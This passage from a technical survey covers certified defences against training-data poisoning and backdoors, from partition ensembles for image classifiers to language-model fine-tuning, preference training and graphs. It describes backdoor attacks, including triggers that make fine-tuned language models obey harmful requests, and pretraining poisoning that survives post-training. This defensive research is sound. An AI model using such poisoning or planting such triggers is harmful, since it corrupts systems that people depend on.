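A certified prediction is correct only if an ensemble trained on clean data classifies the input correctly with the trigger present. A small sticker in the corner of a stop sign would probably not change that ensemble's prediction, but a sticker over the word "stop" might cause a mistake even without poisoning, and no certificate would prevent that mistake.

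The developer can compute the radius for each input as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger. But a large radius is not evidence that the model has no backdoor. Suppose an attacker inserts 500 images with a trigger, so that each of 50 partitions receives about ten. If ten are enough to teach a model the trigger, all 50 models will vote for the attacker's class whenever it appears. The radius is then 24 or 25, the largest possible. The certificate is valid because an attack with that many images could not change the winning class, but it does not cover an attack with 500.

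To guarantee that a small trigger cannot change the prediction either, Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test input and average DPA's votes over the noisy copies. Let t be the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the input with and without the trigger. An attack of size r, together with the trigger, can change any class's share of the vote by at most

r/k + (1 − r/k)t.

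The first term accounts for the models trained on poisoned partitions, and the second for the trigger's effect on the remaining models. With k = 100, an attack of size 10, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a trigger of length 0.25, t is 19.7% and the total is 27.8%. Under this simple bound, the winning class needs a lead of more than 55.5%, compared with 20% when the attacker can only poison the training data. The full method also uses hockey-stick divergences, so it can certify some predictions with smaller leads.

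Saxena and colleagues state the result for r insertions, deletions or substitutions. But if a hash assigns the samples, a substitution can change two partitions and must count as two changes, as in Rose and Oprea's version of the theorem. The developer has to sample the noise, which reintroduces a small probability of error. Extra samples take little compute because the developer trains the k models only once and each sample requires only more predictions.

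### Noise during training

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It limits how much the trained model can depend on any one training record, including a poisoned one. At each step, the usual training method, DP-SGD, includes each record with a small probability, scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Every model can learn from the whole dataset, which avoids DPA's problem of very small partitions. To certify a prediction, the developer trains many models this way and estimates the vote from their predictions.

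Liu and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to certify individual predictions. According to Saxena and colleagues, the 2023 analysis does not account for the greater influence of several poisoned records acting together. If R poisoned records enter the same training step, they can shift the sum of the gradients R times as far as one record can, while the noise stays the same. Radii from the original analysis can therefore be too large, so they need a correction before developers can rely on them.

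Saxena and colleagues obtain tighter certificates by counting how many poisoned records are likely to enter each training step. If a step includes each of 50,000 records with probability 0.00256, it uses about 128 of them, and there is a 77% chance that it includes none of 100 poisoned records. An attack of size R can include from 0 to R insertions, with removals making up the rest. The analysis checks each of these R + 1 combinations separately and numerically adds up the effects over all training steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier type of analysis.

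Longer training weakens the certificate, because each additional pass over the data gives the poisoned records another chance to influence the model. The developer also has to train many complete models, and the noise makes each of them less accurate.

### Certificates without an ensemble

Some classifiers can provide deterministic certificates without an ensemble. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common label among the training samples most similar to the test input. Jia and colleagues also developed certificates for this method. Suppose that, of the 50 nearest images, 30 belong to class 3, 12 to class 5 and 8 to class 1. An inserted image of class 5 can displace one of class 3, narrowing the gap between the two classes by two. The radius is therefore 9, the same as for a DPA ensemble with these vote counts.

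A variant lets every training image within a fixed distance vote. Inserting an image then adds at most one vote without displacing another, and removing an image takes away at most one. Either change narrows the gap by at most one, so the same votes give a radius of 18. Neither version needs training or sampling, but both need a measure of similarity that the attacker cannot corrupt. Their accuracy depends on how well that measure suits the task, and DPA can be about as robust when its base models use the same features.

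Other deterministic certificates analyse the training process. They exist for decision trees, and the gradient-based method that Ooi combined with small ensembles provides them for neural networks. At each training step, this method computes a range for each weight containing every value it could take under any permitted attack. After the last step, it checks whether any combination of weights within these ranges could change the prediction. The method works with ordinary models and learning algorithms, and it covers backdoors as well as attacks on overall accuracy.

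The method's ranges can only overestimate the attacker's influence, and the overestimates build up from step to step, so long training or a large network can make the ranges too wide to certify anything. The method has produced guarantees on data from energy use, medical imaging and autonomous driving. Ooi tested it on the half-moon task, which is much simpler, with only two input values per point. A partition ensemble's certificate depends only on the votes, so the ensemble can classify photographs with deep networks whose training is far too complex for such bounds.

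The next table compares the methods. The certified sizes illustrate what each method can do, but they cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks and count different kinds of change.

| Method | Changes covered | Type of guarantee | Main cost | Example of certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Any insertion or removal; a replacement counts as two | Exact vote count | Each model sees 1/k of the data | 46.44% of CIFAR-10 images at r = 10 |
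| Random labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues | Label flips | Deterministic bound | Limited to linear classifiers on fixed features | Median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 |
| RAB | Small pixel changes to any number of images, and a small trigger | Estimated vote | Many training runs on the full dataset | Total length of 2 over 13,007 digit images |
| Bagging and randomised selection | Any insertion, removal or replacement, each counted as one | Estimated vote, 0.1% error | Many models on small subsets | Under 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 poisoned samples |
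| Bagging with noise, Rose and Oprea | Limited changes to some images and labels, and a small trigger | Estimated vote, 0.1% error | 1,000 to 10,000 models | Over 45% of images of the digits 1 and 7, with 2% of training images altered and a trigger |
| DPA with noise at test time | Insertions and removals, and a small trigger | Estimated average over the noise | Many predictions per input | r = 10 and a trigger of length 0.25, given k = 100 and a 56% lead |
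| DP-SGD | Insertions and removals | Estimated vote | Many noisy training runs on the full dataset | Falls with each pass over the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Any insertion or removal | Exact vote count | Needs features the attacker cannot corrupt | r = 9 for a vote of 30 to 12 among 50 neighbours |
| Bounds on gradient training | Changes to inputs and labels, and triggers | Deterministic bound | Bounds loosen as training continues | 93% of half-moon test points, with 20 of 50,000 training points poisoned |

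## Checking a reported guarantee

Two papers can use "certified accuracy" for different guarantees on the same ensemble. Levine and Feizi use the term for the pointwise figure, which treats each test input separately. Wang and colleagues call that figure the "certified fraction" and keep "certified accuracy" for the collective figure, which assumes that the attacker must use one poisoned training set against the whole test set. Comparing a collective figure with a pointwise one can make a method look better when only the definition has changed.

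### One poisoned training set, many inputs

Suppose a DPA ensemble of four models classifies two photographs of cats, and cat has the lowest class index.

| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | Cat | Dog | Deer |
| B | Dog | Deer | Cat | Cat |

Cat wins on both A and B, with two votes against one each for dog and deer. An attacker with one poisoned sample controls one model. With model 1 or 2, the attacker can overturn A by changing a cat vote to dog, which puts dog ahead by two votes to one. The attacker can't overturn B with either model, because both already vote against cat there. Changing one of those votes can at most tie dog or deer with cat, and cat wins ties. With model 3 or 4, the attacker can overturn B but not A.

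Neither photograph has a certificate at r = 1, so certified accuracy is 0%. But every attack of that size leaves at least one of them correctly classified, so collective certified accuracy is 50%.

The collective figure does not identify which photographs' classifications will withstand poisoning, so it suits a developer who cares about the error rate over a large batch rather than any one decision.

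### The conditional certificate for Finite Aggregation

To compute a collective figure for FA, Wang and colleagues first suppose that the attacker can poison only a given set Q of partitions. As in the ordinary certificate, poisoning partition j can reduce the lead of the predicted class c over a rival c′ by at most L_j votes. If Q contains at most r partitions, the prediction c is safe as long as, for every rival c′,

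(sum of L_j over the partitions in Q) ≤ n_c − n_c′ − [c′ < c].

The ordinary certificate uses the r largest values of L_j in the whole ensemble, which may belong to different partitions for different inputs, while the conditional certificate uses the same partitions for every input. Collective certified accuracy is the lowest share of inputs that are both correct and safe, over all sets Q of at most r partitions.

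Checking every set of r partitions is practical only for very small attacks. With 50 partitions, there are 50 sets at r = 1 but about 10 billion at r = 10. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between certified and collective certified accuracy only at r = 1. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, certified accuracy was 67.85% and collective certified accuracy was 68.79%. Clean accuracy was 70.15%, so 230 of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly but not certified. A single poisoned sample could overturn at most 136 of them.

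The gap shrinks as d grows. With d = 32, the two figures were 68.92% and 69.34%. The gap is probably smaller because each partition then feeds 32 models, which tend to vote in about the same proportions as the whole ensemble. An input that is vulnerable through one partition is therefore probably vulnerable through many others, so a single attack can hit more of the vulnerable inputs. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions there was no gap, because only about four images were vulnerable to one poisoned sample.

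### Searching for the worst attack

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, handle larger attacks with an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For a DPA ensemble, the variable x_i is 1 if the attacker poisons the partition of model i and 0 if not. The solver maximises the number of changed predictions, subject to

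x_1 + x_2 + … + x_k ≤ r.

A prediction counts as changed if some rival class would win once all the poisoned models voted for it. FA's conditional certificate with d = 1 uses the same condition. Subtracting the maximum number of changed predictions from the number of test inputs gives the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same. For collective certified accuracy, the solver counts only predictions that were correct before the attack.

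The solver can ignore every input with a certified radius of at least r, since the prediction for that input cannot change. The remaining problem is still NP-hard. Chen and colleagues found the exact answer within about 100 seconds on two datasets with two classes, but the solver did not finish within their limit of two seconds per input on image datasets with ten classes.

A solver that stops early returns the best attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Only the upper bound gives a valid guarantee, because the solver may have missed a more damaging attack.

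Splitting the test set into batches makes the search easier, because the solver finds the worst attack on each batch separately and adds up the damage. The total may overstate what one shared attack could do but never understates it, so the guarantee remains valid. Batches of one input give the pointwise figure. Larger batches give a better guarantee if the solver finishes, but solving time grows exponentially with batch size. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the best batch size within the time limit ranged from about 75 images for small attacks to 200 for very large ones.

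The next table shows how many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images remain correctly classified under each calculation. The ensemble has 50 models trained on disjoint data. Attack sizes are percentages of the number of models, so 10% is an attack of size 5 and 20% is size 10.

| Attack size | Pointwise | Collective, whole test set | Collective, in batches | Reduction in worst-case damage, in batches |
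|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,305 | 6,410 | 6,490 | 26.8% |
| 10% | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 | 25.0% |
| 15% | 5,186 | 5,342 | 5,553 | 20.2% |
| 20% | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 | 17.8% |
| 25% | 3,884 | 4,006 | 4,341 | 14.7% |

The gain from batches rises from 185 images at the smallest attack size to 457 at the largest, but it falls from 26.8% to 14.7% as a share of the damage that the pointwise calculation allows. Chen and colleagues explain that at larger attack sizes, an attacker has far more combinations to choose from and can usually find one that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions together.

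At an attack size of 10, the collective calculation adds 4.08 percentage points without changing the ensemble. That is more than the largest gain Wang and colleagues report for FA on CIFAR-10, a gain that required 32 times as many models.

The same paper reports "collective robustness", which counts unchanged predictions whether or not they are correct. At an attack size of 5, this figure is 7,854, compared with 6,147 correct predictions. Quoting the first number as accuracy would overstate accuracy by 17 percentage points.

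### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues' programme also covers ordinary bagging, but it then needs a variable for every training sample, because each sample can appear in any combination of subsets. CIFAR-10 therefore requires 50,000 variables instead of 50. The resulting guarantee is poor. With 50 random subsets of 1,000 images, 3,335 test images are guaranteed to remain correct at the smallest attack size in the table, and none at size 5.

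The cause is that some images appear in more subsets than others. An image appears in one of the 50 subsets on average, but by chance about 24 of the 50,000 images appear in six or more. An attacker who picks five of these, with little overlap between their subsets, can affect more than half of the models.

Hash bagging removes this weakness by choosing the subsets with hash functions. If each model should see 1,000 of 50,000 images, the first hash sorts the images into 50 disjoint groups, and one model trains on each. A developer who wants 100 models uses a second hash to sort all the images into another 50 groups, so exactly two models train on each image. With one hash and one model per group, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

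Adding hashes in hash bagging does not bring the benefit that reusing data brings in FA. In FA, a poisoned sample reaches one of a fixed list of model combinations, so the certificate can account for how each combination votes. The hash bagging certificate assumes that an attacker can construct a sample that falls into any chosen group under every hash, and so can pick the most useful model from each set. On Fashion-MNIST, Chen and colleagues gave each model 1% of the data and varied the number of models. The guarantee peaked at 100 models, where hash bagging is identical to DPA, and declined slightly beyond that.

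### How far certificates understate robustness

The gap between a certified radius and the smallest attack that would succeed depends on the base models. The ensemble that distinguished the digits 1 and 7 with one label per model had no gap, because a single label flip beyond the certified radius could have overturned the vote. The gap can be large when the base models resist label flips, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained significantly tighter certificates by using knowledge of those models.

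Collective certificates give a tighter bound than pointwise ones on how much an attacker can lower accuracy across the whole test set, but they still assume that one poisoned sample lets the attacker control a model.

Nobody can yet calculate the true limit for deep networks that learn from images, so the remaining evidence comes from attacks. A successful attack gives an upper limit on robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower one. Wang and Feizi attacked DPA on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They pasted a black square, either 16 pixels wide or a single pixel, into the centre of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels to a target class. Then they pasted the same square into all 50,000 validation images and measured how often the ensemble predicted the target class.

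The table gives the attack's success rate against one model trained on all the data and against DPA with 16 narrower models.

| Altered training images | Large square, one model | Large square, DPA | Single pixel, one model | Single pixel, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
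| 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

With 16 models, no input can have a certified radius above 8. The single-pixel attack had almost no effect even with 3,843 altered images, so the certificate is a poor estimate of how much of this attack the ensemble can withstand. The large-square attack already succeeded on more than a fifth of the inputs with 32 altered images, or about two per model. Altering an image counts as one removal and one insertion, so this attack has size 64, but inserting 32 extra images would probably have worked about as well. For those inputs, the certificate is too low by a factor of perhaps four to eight at most if their radii are near the maximum, and by more if their votes were close.

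### Poisoning overfitting

It isn't obvious why splitting the data should help once the attack is large enough to reach every model. When 1,281 altered images are spread over 16 partitions, each partition receives about 80 of them, still 0.1% of its data. The single-pixel trigger works 67.36% of the time on a single model trained on the full dataset with 0.1% of its images altered. If the trigger's success depended only on the percentage of altered images, it would work about as often on each base model, and voting would not help.

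Wang and Feizi call the missing factor poisoning overfitting. They define it as a drop in the attack's success rate when the training set shrinks but the poisoned share stays the same. With only 80 examples, a network can fit each altered image individually without learning the general rule that a black pixel in the centre means the target class. The large square is easier to learn and needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues' result for language models fits this account, since the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

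The experiment does not completely isolate the effect. The 16 base models were also narrower and made fewer training updates than the single model, and the ensemble was much less accurate on clean data. A network that learns less about ordinary images may also learn less about the trigger. Attacking a single narrow model trained on all the data would help separate the two explanations.

Poisoning overfitting depends on the attack and the learner, so a developer cannot rely on it against an unknown attacker. With 384 altered images, the large square worked almost as well against the ensemble as against the single model. A determined attacker would look for a trigger that networks learn from very few examples. Wang and Feizi leave the design of such attacks to future work. They also cite a benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues in which DPA and FA were fairly effective against several existing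 attacks. Ghitu and Wicker expect language-model ensembles to withstand more than their certificates guarantee. None of these tests used an attack built to defeat a partition ensemble.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a less favourable result in malware detection. It describes Bi-Iocane, a poisoning attack that exploits disagreements between antivirus software and detectors based on machine learning. In its tests, six defences, including DPA, gave only limited protection, and for most combinations of detector and defence the attack's success rate stayed close to the undefended level. The paper attributes this to most defences looking for poisoned samples with abnormal features, but that cannot explain a failure of DPA, which does not look for abnormal samples. A successful attack contradicts a certificate only if the attack's size is within the certified radius. The result is therefore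 a reason not to count on robustness beyond the certificate, but it does not measure how tight the certificate is.

### Six checks on a published figure

Besides establishing whether a figure is pointwise or collective, an auditor can make six checks, mostly from the paper and its code.

1. Find out what counts as one poisoned sample. DPA counts a replacement as two, sampled bagging counts it as one, and SS-DPA covers only label flips, so equal radii can describe different attacks.

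2. Check whether the theorem covers attacks up to the stated size or only smaller ones, as in ROE. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, certified accuracy falls by about 2.6 points per extra poisoned sample between r = 10 and r = 15. An off-by-one error can therefore be as large as the improvement a new method claims.

3. Ask whether the certificate can be wrong, and which classifier it protects. An error probability may apply to each input or to the whole test set, and only in the first case do invalid certificates accumulate across the test set. A sampled certificate also concerns the vote over all possible subsets, not the particular subsets the developer drew. On Electricity, a dataset of price movements, Chen and colleagues' sampled certificate for 40 models covered 6,506 of 10,000 inputs at an attack size where the exact calculation for those subsets covered none.

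4. Look for anything the base models share, such as a feature network, normalisation constants or tuned settings. If it depends on untrusted data, one poisoned sample could change every vote, and the certificate does not cover that data.

5. Compare methods at equal compute, and at more than one level of it. FA with d = 16 trains 16 times as many models as DPA. But giving every method the same small number of models can be unfair too. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 20 models, the sampled certificate covered nothing. If a total error of 0.1% is divided among 10,000 inputs, even 20 unanimous votes prove only that the class has at least 45% of all possible votes, which is not a majority.

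6. Convert the attack size into a share of the training set. An attack of size 10 is 0.02% of CIFAR-10, and one of size 300 is 0.5% of MNIST. Chen and colleagues' "25%" for CIFAR-10 is a percentage of 50 models, so it means 12 or 13 images, or about 0.025% of the data. Comparing the stated size with the theoretical limit can expose a mistake in the units. On Bank, a telemarketing dataset, they used 40 models built from two hashes with 20 groups each. An attack of "50%" of 40 models would be 20 insertions, enough to reach every model, yet the table lists 115 predictions as guaranteed. The percentages must refer to the 20 groups of each hash, which makes the attack half as large as the label suggests.

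## Extending the method to language models, graphs and other data

DPA's proof also covers text, graphs and tables, but each makes either the splitting of the data or the counting of votes harder.

### One vote per token

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of about 50,000 based on the text so far. Ghitu and Wicker divide a fine-tuning dataset into disjoint partitions and fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each. The copies generate an answer by voting on the first token, adding the winner to the text, voting on the second, and so on. A poisoned training example affects only one copy, so it can change at most one vote on each token.

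Each token's vote has its own DPA radius, but that radius is valid only if the preceding text stays the same. An attacker who can change the third token also changes the models' input for the fourth vote. The radius for a sequence of tokens is therefore the smallest of their individual radii. Suppose the first four tokens have radii of 9, 7, 4 and 8. An attack of size 4 cannot change the first token, so the models' input for the second vote stays the same. The same reasoning applies to each later vote, so the four tokens together have a radius of 4.

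This radius can only shrink as the answer gets longer. It also rules out many harmless changes, since an answer can often begin with a different word and mean the same thing.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability from validity. An answer is stable at a given attack size if no attack of that size can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attack can make the ensemble produce any output on a list of harmful ones. A laboratory instruction to weigh out 2.3 grams of a chemical calls for stability, since changing one digit matters. Validity is enough for advice on cleaning a kitchen, which can begin with "You" or "To" as long as it doesn't tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia.

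Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), finds how many votes an attacker must change to make one particular output win. Suppose 20 models vote on which tool an assistant should use. Nine choose "search mail", eight choose "read mail", three choose "list files" and none choose "send payment". The stability radius is 0, because one changed vote can put "read mail" ahead. Making "send payment" win takes seven changed votes. The attacker's best plan is to take each vote from whichever tool is leading and give it to "send payment". After six changes "send payment" has six votes, but at least one other tool still has six or more. The seventh change puts it ahead, so the validity radius is 6.

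In general, let n_t be the target's votes and n_c the votes for another output c. The attacker needs the smallest r for which

(sum over c ≠ t of max(0, n_c − n_t − r + 1)) ≤ r.

The left side is the number of votes that the other outputs must lose for the target to beat each of them with n_t + r votes. If the target wins ties, the "+ 1" disappears and six changed votes are enough in the example.

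The paper's closing formula needs correcting before it is implemented. It gives the target class's vote total at the point where it catches up with the leaders, but the number of poisoned samples is that total minus the votes the target already had. In the earlier example with votes of 30, 12 and 8, the class with 12 votes needs ten changed votes to win, but the printed formula gives 21. The formula is correct only for a target that starts with no votes.

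Validity also depends on the list, because a certificate against one harmful sentence does not cover a paraphrase of it, and nobody can list every harmful answer to an open question. Validity is most useful where the possible outputs are few and known in advance, as with a fixed set of tools.

### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow, because all the models must finish one vote before any can start on the next. In phrase-level certification, each model writes several tokens independently, and the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. The certificate is the same as for single tokens, with phrases in place of classes. However, different wordings of the same answer split the vote and shrink the margin. For example, "I cannot help with that" and "I can't help with that" count as different phrases. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens as a compromise. With five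 tokens per phrase, checking validity took about a fifth of the computation, and the guarantees were similar.

Radii were larger for phrases later in the answer because the models tended to settle into the same stock refusals or harmless sentences, so their votes agreed. A large radius on such text is weak evidence that the ensemble protects useful answers.

For a harmful phrase, TPA takes the smallest radius over the phrase's tokens, as it does for stability. This is safe but pessimistic, because an attacker must win the vote on every token to produce the full phrase, and so needs at least as much poisoning as the hardest token requires.

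Conversations give the defender a similar advantage. If a user responds to bad advice with "Are you sure?", the attacker has to win a second vote with the same poisoned partitions. Ghitu and Wicker therefore adapt the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues, which search for the single attack that does the most damage across a batch of inputs. They test their method on batches of 100 prompts rather than real conversations. In a conversation, the second vote would also depend on the first answer, which the models read as part of their input.

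### Certified tool calls

The largest test used an assistant that chooses among 150 tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each partition using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful.

The median certified radius was 249, just below the ceiling of 250. This corresponds to inserting or removing 0.5% of the training set, or replacing half as much. The models must therefore have voted almost unanimously on at least half of the tool calls. With 100 examples each, they could hardly have agreed so closely without the shared pretraining.

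The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the pretrained model without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning helps even on tiny partitions. But Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

On one graphics card, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster, but with a lower accuracy of 54% and a median radius of 163.

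### Certified preference training

Developers also train language models on human preferences, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs into 20 partitions and trained three models of about one, two and four billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token has a certificate. The first token matters because many attacks work by getting a model to begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry".

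| Model | Property and voting rule | Attack size 1 | Attack size 5 | Attack size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plurality | 94.64% | 70.21% | 45.54% |
| OLMo-1B | Stability, run-off (ROE) | 100% | 96.33% | 62.01% |
| OLMo-1B | Validity, plurality (TPA) | 100% | 99.10% | 54.78% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plurality | 86.30% | 45.23% | 9.60% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, run-off (ROE) | 100% | 90.62% | 42.41% |
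| Gemma2-2B | Validity, plurality (TPA) | 100% | 98.50% | 26.19% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plurality | 91.81% | 67.41% | 22.54% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, run-off (ROE) | 100% | 94.79% | 53.86% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity, plurality (TPA) | 100% | 95.59% | 38.61% |

The second round of voting helps far more here than on images, where it usually added a few points. One likely reason is that many first tokens are near-synonyms, so plurality votes split even when the models broadly agree. At attack size 9, the run-off certifies an unchanged output on more prompts than TPA certifies as safe from one particular harmful token. Guaranteeing that an output won't change also guarantees that it won't become harmful, so the run-off is also worth considering for developers who want validity.

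Longer stretches of text are harder to certify. With the run-off, the average certified answer was about 8 tokens long at attack size 1 and about one token at size 9. For validity under TPA, the averages were 20 to 25 tokens at size 1 and 8 to 9 tokens at size 9. The models chose tokens with some randomness, so a developer must fix the random seeds for these certificates to hold.

The paper's main validity result is much stronger, with more than 90% of prompts certified at attack size 9. It comes from the collective certificate and is hard to reconcile with the figures for single prompts. At attack size 7, TPA leaves 17.43% of OLMo-1B's prompts uncertified. An attacker who picks nine of the 20 partitions at random would overturn each of these prompts more than half the time, so some choice of nine must overturn at least 8% of all prompts. The collective certificate could then cover at most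 92% of prompts, but the paper reports 99.00%. The figures for the other two models conflict in the same way.

A mistake in the optimisation problem could explain the conflict. As printed, the problem lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the proof, those are the models the attacker cannot use. If the calculation used the printed version, the attacker could do almost nothing, and nearly every prompt would appear safe. Until someone repeats the calculation, the single-prompt figures are the ones to use.

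Ghitu and Wicker do not compare the quality of the ensemble's answers with those of a single model, so how much usefulness is lost by splitting preference data is also unknown. They list instruction following among the tasks they certify but report no separate experiment on it. The closest evidence is their tool-calling test, which used supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model to follow instructions. They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than preference training, but they compare 500 partitions on one task with 20 on another, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

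### An attack on a tenth of the preference data

The same ensembles withstood an attack far larger than their certificates covered. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make the model bring up a chosen subject. They measured success as the increase in how often the subject appeared after the phrase, compared with a model trained on clean data. For OLMo-1B with Donald Trump as the subject, the attack's success rate was 35.7% on a single model and 1.49% on the 20-model ensemble. Across three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness, the rate never exceeded 5.73% for the ensemble but reached 48.9% for a single model.

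No certificate explains this result, because a vote among 20 models can certify robustness to at most ten poisoned samples. The attack poisoned a tenth of the dataset, which is thousands of pairs and enough to poison every partition heavily. Some of the protection may come from shorter training rather than voting. The single model was trained for 5,000 weight updates and each ensemble member for only 250, so each member had fewer chances to learn the trigger. Testing one member alone would separate the two effects. Like the attacks in earlier tests, this one was not designed to exploit the ensemble.

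### Budgets for fine-tuning and for pretraining

In fine-tuning, as in pretraining, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Extra clean data therefore gives a single model little protection against a fixed number of poisoned samples, but it can help a partition ensemble more by allowing more partitions and thus larger radii.

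The certified radius of 249 covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it is not comparable to the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The radius for pretraining documents is zero because all 500 copies share one pretrained model.

To certify against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would need to pretrain at least 500 separate models. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Models that small would be useless for most of what people want from the large one.

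Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then gave the models three stages of clean post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a four-billion-parameter model still showed the attacker's chosen behaviour on 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. This is a weak effect from a single training run, and a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 200 times as much poison and a more effective trigger, the figure was 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 92.7% for the four-billion-parameter model. A certificate against even 2,500 poisoned documents would need at least 5,000 models, each trained on about 20 million tokens.

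### Graphs with too little to share out

In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and some nodes have a label for the paper's subject. A graph neural network classifies the remaining nodes by combining each paper's own features, such as its words, with those of its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter labels and edges but not features. They assign each label to a partition by hashing the features of its node, and each edge by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins. Flipping a label, or inserting or deleting an edge, therefore affects only one partition. Moving an edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, like any other replacement.

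Graph datasets are difficult to partition because they contain few labels and few edges. Cora-ML, a standard citation graph, has 2,810 papers in seven classes, with 843 training labels and 7,981 edges. With 80 partitions, each model trains on about ten labels, or one or two per class, and clean accuracy falls from 78.77% to about 40%.

Splitting the edges harms accuracy differently, by leaving most papers with no neighbours. With 100 partitions, each model has about 80 edges for 2,810 papers, so the network must rely mostly on each paper's own features. A plain network that ignores edges classifies 74.02% of the papers correctly, and no attack on the edges can affect it. An edge certificate is therefore useful only if the ensemble is more accurate than that, and with simple partitioning the ensemble's accuracy falls below 74.02% beyond about 30 partitions.

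Gosch and colleagues use a method called ST-GPA to make up for the missing labels and edges in each partition. To add labels, it first spreads the known ones along the edges, giving each paper a score for each class based on its neighbours' scores. It then provisionally labels the 50 highest-scoring papers in each class with that class, which on Cora-ML increases the number of labels from ten to as many as 360. A graph network trained on these labels adds its most confident predictions as further labels, and a final network learns from the enlarged set. To add edges, the method trains a network on the partition and links papers that the network confidently places in the same class.

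These steps generally restore clean accuracy to 70–80%. They do not weaken the proof, because each model generates its extra labels and edges using only its own partition and the trusted data. A poisoned label can therefore affect only the model that received it.

The edge results need to be compared with those of the same procedure run without real edges, which would be completely immune to edge poisoning. With 800 partitions, each Cora-ML model has only about ten real edges, and nearly all the structure it uses comes from its own predictions. If the version without real edges were equally accurate, partitioning the edges would serve no purpose.

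On small graphs, it is much harder to certify predictions against poisoning of both labels and edges than against either alone. If the attacker can only flip labels, a model with ten labels can still spread them over all the edges, which are trusted, and if the attacker can only change edges, each model can learn from all the labels. When the attacker can alter both, each model has only a fraction of the labels and edges, so neither can make up for the shortage of the other. Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten partitions on the smaller graphs, which limits the radius to five. Clean accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points, but hardly any predictions were certified against even one poisoned label or edge.

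The limit of ten does not apply to every graph. PubMed, a graph of medical papers, supported 200 to 250 partitions in the joint setting. It has about seven times as many papers as Cora-ML and only three classes, so even with 250 partitions each model has about eight labels per class, compared with about 12 for Cora-ML with ten partitions.

Both ways of filling the gaps assume that linked papers usually share a class. On artificial graphs, Gosch and colleagues found a benefit when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and strong results when more than 70% did. A graph of buyers and sellers, in which most links join different kinds of node, would need another method. The features must also be clean, because every model uses them and the hash depends on them.

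### Splitting by feature

In a table of sensor readings, an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify one column in every row. DPA gives no useful certificate against this attack, because it can change every sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the columns rather than the rows among the models. As with their groups of pixels, each falsified feature then affects only one model, in both training and test data.

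Splitting the features creates a new difficulty, because some features are informative only in combination and may go to different models. On CIFAR-10, where the features are pixels, an ensemble with a median radius of 10 pixels had a clean accuracy of 75.0%. Raising the median to 13 reduced accuracy to 62.4%.

### Predicting a number

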